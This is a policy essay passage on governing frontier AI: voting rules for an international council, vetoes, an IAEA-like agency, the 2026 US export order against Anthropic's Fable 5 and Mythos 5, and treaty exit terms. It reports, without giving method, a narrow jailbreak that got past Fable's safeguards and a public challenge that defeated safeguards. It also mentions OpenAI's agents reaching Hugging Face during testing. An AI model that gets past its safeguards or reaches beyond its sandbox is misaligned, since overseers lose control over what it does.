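If only the countries that build frontier AI sat on the council, its members could enforce its decisions at home and would understand what they were voting on. But they would also be judging their own companies. Most of the people exposed to a global accident would have no vote, and neither would the countries that most fear losing access to AI.

Giving every state one vote solves that problem, but it would let governments representing very few people pass a resolution that requires a two-thirds majority. The smallest two thirds of the UN's members together have only about 8 percent of the world's population. They could not make the United States or China obey the resolution. Such a council would not necessarily be cautious, judging by the vote on the Russian resolution.

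Allocating votes by population would give China and India together about 35 percent, enough to block anything that needs two thirds. The United States would have about 4 percent and would be unlikely to join. Allocating votes by computing power would let the United States dominate. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that it had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had catalogued, compared with 15 percent for China. Worse, countries could gain votes by building more data centres, which would encourage the expansion the council was supposed to control.

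A member's share of the votes can also differ greatly from its influence. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, the three large members had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal normally needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other countries' votes could never add up to exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. But if three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and the threshold is 51, any two can win, so the smallest has as much influence as the others. Negotiators who agree on the weights before the threshold may not notice how much influence they have given up.

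Requiring separate majorities from different groups of countries is the most promising compromise. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI council could require a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of those that do not, so that neither group could permit an expansion alone. Either group could also block a new limit, so if the council's main purpose is to prevent unsafe steps, it should also refuse expansions by default. Each group should be large enough that two friendly governments cannot control it, as they can in the Seabed Authority's smaller chambers.

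### Vetoes

The Security Council passes a substantive resolution if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. If expansion is legal unless the council limits it, the United States and China can each veto limits on their own developers. If expansion instead requires the council's permission, each can veto expansion by the other's developers. Governments that already have the technology would probably prefer the first rule.

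Disagreement over the veto has helped block an international authority before. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international body should control dangerous nuclear activities, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violation. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, and partly because it objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. The episode suggests that fear of a technology may not be enough to persuade great powers to let others outvote them.

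The best argument for a veto is that it keeps powerful states inside an organisation they would otherwise leave or ignore. A council could limit its main members' veto to permissions and decide on inspections and findings of fact by majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this for inspections. However, states have apparently never used its procedure for inspecting suspected sites, so nobody knows whether a great power would let inspectors in.

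### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023 several academics and companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed or supported an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Belfield (2024) described how it might work in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His proposed agency would set safety standards, monitor and inspect developers and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. National regulators would decide on each expansion under common standards, without a vote by the agency. Only countries whose regulatory systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

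One of the three criticisms of the nuclear comparison that Belfield answers is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replied that the main powers already saw frontier AI as a national security problem and that testing would provide evidence about the rest. Testing has since provided a good deal of evidence, but the US government now rejects global governance of AI development outright, so the political part of his answer looks weaker than it did in 2024.

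Belfield also answers critics who object that software is intangible by pointing out that a frontier training run in 2030 might use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. This is convincing for training, but inspectors at data centres can do little about weights that somebody has already copied.

According to Belfield, most assessments reject the last criticism, that the IAEA has failed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, and the world has so far survived. A similar record for AI would be a considerable success to people who fear cyberattacks or weapons made with AI. It would not be good enough for Scher and colleagues, who think a single superintelligence could be fatal.

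The IAEA's voting rules deserve more attention than these debates have given them. Its board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general membership elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. Scher and colleagues say that their two-member council emulates this board, but its voting rules are very different, even though its tasks are similar.

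In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December because no permanent member vetoed them. In 2011 the board reported Syria for building a secret reactor, and the Security Council did nothing. An AI agency with the same structure could find by majority vote that a country had trained a forbidden model, but the United States or China could still veto any Security Council response against itself or a close ally. The control over chips that Belfield proposes would give the agency some power of its own, at least over countries that cannot make advanced chips themselves.

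## When national governments decide for themselves

AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so national governments are the only public bodies that can stop a frontier model today. The United States did so on 12 June 2026, when it barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted in about a day, relying on evidence that specialists disputed and a law that Congress had written for other technologies.

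### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few vetted organisations, while Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and went to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June,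 by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. That included Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's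 country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted in the Miami Herald said the department had never used this power. The second lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

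Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considers the legal basis plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky".

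No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### What the jailbreak proved

The government's case begins with Anthropic's repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. The company then released one with safeguards that a business partner bypassed within two days. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fox Business' *Trump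 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had also told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

Officials also worried about who already had access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic got the government's approval for a list of 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model and then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links with China. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. A government that believes this has good reason to act quickly and keep its evidence secret.

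Anthropic disputed the evidence the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the release. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

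Anthropic later gave the same tasks to eight other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, a fact the first statement had not mentioned. But all eight other models could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal to lose because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models can repeat them, and the government has apparently not published a contrary result. If the jailbreak should be judged by what it added to an attacker's existing tools, Anthropic has the stronger argument.

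An official could reply that this is the wrong measure. A jailbreak of a weak model gives access to a weak model, whereas a small flaw in Fable's safeguards might lead to a larger one that exposes the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, differ from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviours. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable, but conceded that somebody probably would in time. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how well a minor failure predicts a serious one, and they could have learned something about that from more testing.

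### On what terms Commerce lifted the order

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of organisations, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place (letter reported in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (post quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

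In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports these terms from Lutnick's letter in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing the requirement and that the detailed terms remain secret.

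Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the bargain. It said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, but if CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its opinion supports the company's view of the original order.

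The government can fairly claim that its pressure produced a repair and a better testing arrangement within three weeks. It also gained something close to a licensing power, which its own executive order had disclaimed ten days before the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for a letter of its own.

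### The order as a way to handle disputed evidence

A government that acts on disputed evidence should give written reasons, take independent advice, choose a measure no broader than the danger requires, and let somebody review the decision. The June order did badly on all four, although the government can partly defend it on each.

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without written reasons, the company had to guess which fault to repair. Six days after the letter, four members of Congress, two from each party, put 12 questions to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) shows that they asked what the factual basis of the order was, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.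 Officials can reasonably withhold intelligence about China from the public, but they could have given the details to Anthropic staff with security clearances, or later to a judge.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other departments had conducted a review and said that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Other parts of the government were still involved from the start. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined the calls with Anthropic that preceded the order, according to the Politico account that IAPP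 summarises. The National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two White House offices among the participants in the technical talks after the shutdown.

CAISI is the obvious source of advice, but it is part of the department that issued the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its head. Rasser proposes turning it into an agency with fixed terms, protected funding and a duty to publish findings.

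The order was also badly matched to the danger. A ban on foreigners made little sense as a response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak on Fable. The ban fits the worry about Chinese access better, but it also cut off allies and companies that the government had approved. Rasser suggests a scale of remedies, in which a narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to fix the fault, but people close to the company deny that it refused. A written request with a deadline would have left much less room for this dispute.

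The government imposed the order without a hearing or an expiry date. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual rules under which American courts review government agencies, so a company challenging them has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Rasser proposes giving the government 72 hours for an emergency review, followed by a temporary order that lapses unless an independent body confirms the finding and the agency publishes its reasons within 30 days. His deadline would not have shortened the actual order, which ended sooner. But a company that knows an order will expire can refuse unreasonable terms, which Anthropic could not easily do.

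There is still a case for giving the government the power to act within a day. Anthropic hosts both models, so it could reverse an unnecessary shutdown, but the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might be irreversible. The company says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides disagree more about how Lutnick used this power than about whether the government should have it.

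### Standing powers in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union has the kind of procedure the United States lacked. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, ten times the most that the draft US-Chinese agreement would allow. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

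If Amazon's report had gone to Brussels, the European Commission's scientific panel of independent experts could have sent the Commission a "qualified alert", which must set out the facts and the reasons for suspecting a specific risk to the EU. The Commission could then have demanded documents, tested the model itself and discussed remedies with Anthropic. If Anthropic had offered to retrain its classifier, the Commission could have made that promise binding. It could have ordered Anthropic to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, only if testing had raised a serious and well-supported concern, and Anthropic could have challenged the order in the EU's courts. This process is a better way to find out who is right, but it is probably slower, and the Commission may ignore an alert.

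Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Under the accompanying standard, at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A service is therefore barred until it is approved, as supporters of a strict council would want. But much of the test concerns political content, so a model that passes may still be able to break into a hospital's network. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

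The American government normally relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and directs agencies to develop classified tests that determine which models count. In September, Trump and six companies added an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Kessler's testimony suggests that the arrangement is less voluntary in practice. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal".

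Illinois instead requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own safety rules, but the company does not need the auditor's consent to release a model.

| Power | Who advises | Who decides | If nobody decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission staff and the scientific panel | European Commission | The model stays on the market | EU courts |
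| Chinese filing rules | Testers and regional regulators | Cyberspace Administration | No public launch | Possible in law, but risky for a company that needs the regulator's goodwill |
| US export order | The Commerce Department's own testers | Commerce Secretary | The model stays available | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US executive order and accord | Government testers and outside auditors | The developer | The release goes ahead | Nothing to appeal |
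| Illinois audit law | Independent auditors | The developer | The release goes ahead | Courts, for disputes about compliance |

Only the Chinese system makes a company wait for permission, and none of them requires a permit for a training run.

### The maize that Europe neither approved nor rejected

The EU has been deciding on genetically modified crops, whose safety its members dispute, for more than 20 years. A company that wants to sell or grow one applies to a national authority, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft, which now means 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population. If there is no such majority either way, they vote again in an appeal committee, and if that vote is also inconclusive, the decision returns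 to the Commission.

This last resort became the normal procedure. The Commission reported in 2015 that the states had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation since the current rules took effect. For imported food and animal feed, the Commission usually followed the scientists' advice and approved the product.

It was more hesitant about crops that farmers would grow in Europe. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow a maize called 1507, which resists certain insects, and the food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005. The Commission delayed so long that in 2013 an EU court ruled that it had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers finally discussed the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, including Germany. Because votes depended partly on population, the 19 opponents still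 fell short of a qualified majority. The health commissioner said that the Commission would have to approve the maize, but it never did.

A government risks very little by abstaining under this system. Its abstention helps neither side reach a qualified majority, and its ministers can tell farmers they did not block the crop and environmentalists they did not support it. The Commission proposed in 2017 to stop counting abstentions in the final round, but the proposal did not become law. A council on AI could require each member to vote yes or no and give a reason, and it should decide beforehand which answer applies if neither side wins. The AI Act avoids the deadlock by letting the Commission act against a model without a vote of the member states. That makes a decision more likely, but the Commission alone is responsible for it, and governments may later disown it.

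The courts have also enforced the order of the steps. In 2010 the Commission approved Amflora, a genetically modified potato grown for industrial starch. Hungary sued, and in 2013 a court annulled the approval because the Commission had obtained a new scientific opinion and changed its draft without sending the new version back to the committees of member states. The American drug regulator similarly approved Aduhelm on a ground it had not asked its advisers to consider, but nobody overturned that decision.

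In 2015 the EU found a partial solution by letting each state ban the cultivation of an approved crop on its own territory without having to dispute the crop's safety. Seventeen countries and four regions in other countries used this right. The compromise works fairly well for maize because the crop is grown in a fixed place. A state can likewise tell a company not to offer a hosted model to its residents, but that wouldn't stop someone in a neighbouring country from using the model to attack it.

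### Five careful countries

Supporters of a world council often understate the case for leaving decisions to national governments. Governments can act within hours, as Washington did, while the climate panel needs years to agree on a text. Governments also already have courts, inspectors and police. Many answer to voters, and none controls the world, so others can avoid or correct a bad decision by one. An international body with power over the most capable AI would attract anyone who wanted to rule through it, and nobody could escape its mistakes. When countries decide differently, the cautious ones can also learn from what happens in the bolder ones.

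Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) add a practical argument for national rules. They contend that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. But they argue that it could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they think China and European states do.

National decisions also affect people in other countries, because both the harm from AI and the effects of a shutdown cross borders. In June, a US government order took away tools that some allies were using for their cyber defence. European hospitals and banks had no vote in that decision, which members of the European Parliament called a "kill switch". Wrongly permitting a deployment could have affected those hospitals and banks just as much.

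Permissions raise a further problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates independently whether the step is wise. It happens if even one of them decides to go ahead, and the one who does is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. If each of five countries has a 10 percent chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous step, the chance that at least one allows it is:

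1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Even if each of five countries is right nine times out of ten, the world is exposed to the danger 41 percent of the time. With ten countries, the figure rises to 65 percent. National decision-making resembles a council that approves expansion on a single yes vote, which was the most dangerous voting rule for a five-member council.

The example exaggerates today's risk in one respect, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. With only two countries, the chance that at least one government errs is 19 percent. If all the governments relied on the same test, as members of a council might, they would make the same mistake and the chance would stay at 10 percent. Competition raises the risk, since a government that expects its rival to proceed may allow a step it would otherwise refuse.

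The curse can also block good steps, because when any one actor can stop something, the most pessimistic one decides for everybody. This is closer to what happened with Fable. Which problem arises depends largely on how a developer releases a model. The country where the developer is based can switch off a hosted model worldwide, whatever other governments think. Once a company publishes the weights, the most permissive country has in effect decided for all the others.

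Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that an actor that is alone in wanting to proceed should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it may be wrong. This advice can lead to mistakes, because a lone dissenter is sometimes better informed than the rest. But a government could follow it without giving up its right to decide. Before allowing a company to publish the weights of a very capable model, for instance, it could ask the testing institutes of four or five other countries for their assessments and publish its reasons if it overruled them.

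### Certifying the regulators

Belfield's atomic agency for AI would certify national regulators and leave each decision to them. Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar middle course in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their international organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, if their regulators enforced minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain or rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips.

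Trager and colleagues took aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries can respond to its findings by restricting flights. In 2015 the agency found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later barred them from opening new US routes. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and the agency withdrew its warning in 2017.

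Such a system works less well when the weak regulator belongs to a powerful country. American officials approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on that approval. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after the EU. Europe carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. The other regulators could correct the American mistake only because they had kept the expertise and the legal power to disagree.

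In the example of the five countries, suppose certification improved supervision everywhere and cut each country's chance of wrongly allowing the dangerous step from 10 to 2 percent. The chance that at least one country allows it would then fall from 41 to about 10 percent. If one country stayed out of the scheme and remained at 10 percent, the combined chance would be 17 percent. If developers moved to that country and it became less careful as a result, raising its own chance to 30 percent, most of the benefit would be lost and the combined chance would be 35 percent.

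The countries that matter most are the most likely to remain outside the organisation. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and its voluntary process and emergency letters together would probably not meet any serious standard. China has a stricter default but tests for the wrong dangers. Europe might qualify, but few frontier developers are based there. If the organisation certified the United States and China for diplomatic reasons, it would falsely reassure the rest of the world. If it refused them, its members would have to stop buying the AI products their economies increasingly depend on.

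Rasser proposes a less ambitious route. The United States and its allies would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align export controls much later. An international network of testing bodies with ten member governments already exists. Mutual recognition would spare companies from repeating the same test in every country, but the 737 MAX case is a reason for each government to keep enough staff to repeat a test when it has doubts.

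### Conditions for access to a market

A country that hosts no frontier developer can still refuse to let one sell there. The EU has about 450 million people, and a developer that wants to sell to them has to accept the EU's rules on testing and reporting. If the developer follows those rules everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions, the rules will also protect people outside the EU.

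Modified crops again provide a precedent. In 2010 American regulators cleared MIR162, a maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta, and farmers began to grow it before China had approved it for import. In late 2013 China began rejecting shipments that contained traces of it. American farmers, including many who had never planted MIR162, sued Syngenta over the fall in prices, and the company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. Seed companies learned from the case that selling a product approved at home can be ruinously expensive if a major importer has not yet approved it.

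Small countries have less to bargain with. Barbados wants to make the right to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of sale, but a developer could decline to sell there. Several small countries insisting on the same clause would be harder to ignore, particularly if the EU or India joined them.

Such conditions also have drawbacks for those who impose them. A developer may hold back a new model from a strict market, which leaves hospitals and banks there with older defences while attackers abroad use newer tools. Rasser warns that unpredictable American restrictions could drive customers to cheaper Chinese models, and overly strict conditions could do the same. Trading partners may retaliate. After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions on modified crops. A government that wants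 its conditions to survive such a challenge should apply the same test to domestic and foreign models and be able to produce the evidence behind it.

A government cannot use market access to influence what a company does with a system before selling it, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during testing. Other countries still depend on the government where the developer works to oversee training runs and internal use, unless they control something the developer needs, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them.

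## How a limit is reviewed, relaxed or abandoned

Before a government agrees to limit AI, it will want to know how the limit ends. It will want the limit lifted if the danger turns out to be small, and it will want to leave if a rival cheats. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating exit terms in advance to discussing divorce before a wedding, and treats exit clauses as a way to manage risk. He cites a study of 142 randomly chosen international agreements, 60 percent of which had an exit clause.

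An exit clause can bring more countries into a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 agreements and found that states were more likely to sign when members had to give relatively long notice before leaving. Long notice protects each member against others leaving suddenly. But in the economic model in Richardson and Stähler's *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility of exit reduces how much cooperation is worth agreeing to. If a council includes an exit clause, it might therefore get more signatures but a weaker limit.

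### What would have to be true before a limit rises

In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should have to happen before states loosen a limit on AI. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and that some less capable countries have not. The members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

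Finke separates loosening an agreement from ending it. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement for good. He expects a series of gradual increases, though a high enough cap would amount to no agreement. The distinction matters because inspections can continue after a small increase, and members can lower the cap again if raising it was a mistake.

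A survey of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer found that none defines a success that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, so AI negotiators would have little to copy when drafting such a condition.

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper and others may try to keep the limit for good.
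2. Sovereignty: members keep enough freedom to change their minds.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, from evidence that all members trust.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

He then rates seven types of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit has no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
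| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The members specify the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

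These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. Progress in safety and readiness is the only condition he rates high on accuracy, but nobody has written that condition yet, and he says that nobody knows how best to measure such progress.

The members could instead wait for a period without incidents, but they would have to agree on which incidents count, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. A year without incidents under the limit would also provide little evidence of what would happen without it. A global project would reduce the pressure to race, but if the limit could be lifted only once a particular country joined, that country could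 keep it in force by refusing.

Precedent may deserve more weight than Finke gives it. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign agreements whose exit clauses resembled those they had accepted before, possibly because their legal advisers prefer familiar wording. A new condition, however clever, could therefore keep some states from joining a treaty.

### When the experts have to agree first

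The members could appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approves. They would first have to decide what to ask the council. Finke considers asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, his rule would end the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it in place. This must be a slip, since a lower risk is the best reason to keep the agreement.

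Even with the rule corrected, the experts would be deciding how much risk is acceptable on behalf of governments that may be more cautious or less cautious than they are. Finke expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. New evidence could bring them together, but eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried specialists in 2023 hardly changed either side's views. Whoever appointed the experts would also have a good idea beforehand of what they would decide.

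The members could ask narrower questions instead. Finke mentions mathematical proof that a system obeys its safety requirements, a full explanation of its outputs in concepts people understand, and resistance to determined attackers. He does not recommend any of these as a condition, and one of his examples shows that raising a cap after one successful test can be too soon. In 2025, testers spent about 3,000 hours on Anthropic's safeguards without finding a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards completely within five days.

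### What happens after five years

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the members' approval. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they had agreed on any limits. Finke would impose the limits first, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

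The advantage of this plan is that nobody needs to define safe AI today. Its weakness is that an extension needs agreement, so the cap disappears if the members cannot agree. A country that wants to expand only has to reject every draft, and its companies can buy chips and prepare for the day the cap ends. Finke suggests that a subset of the members could approve the conditions, which would make such a veto harder. Alternatively, the cap could rise by a small fixed step if the members reach no decision. Those who want a permanent limit and those who want none would then both have a reason to negotiate.

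Two nuclear treaties show how much the wording of a renewal clause matters. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, required its members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending it was not an option, and in 1995 they made it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the two governments could extend by at most five years. They extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

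### Why four months

Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. His example is a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

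That reasoning depends on Finke's assumption of a high cap, close to what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. Under the much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, about 400 H100 chips could reach the limit in a month, and a country could put those in an existing building. Four months would then be too slow for the scenario Finke worries about. The reasoning also depends on the members noticing the construction on the first day.

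Four months' notice may be too short for members who worry more about each other than about outsiders. A large member already has chips and engineers, so it could start a forbidden training run the day its notice expires. In a study that Finke cites, about 70% of 86 agreements require more than four months. *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It, part of an earlier draft treaty, requires 12 months, during which the departing state must also help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This prevents a state from leaving in order to build such AI, but a government that wants to do so would gain nothing from leaving lawfully and might cheat instead. Negotiators could combine the two periods by requiring four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building such AI and 12 months otherwise.

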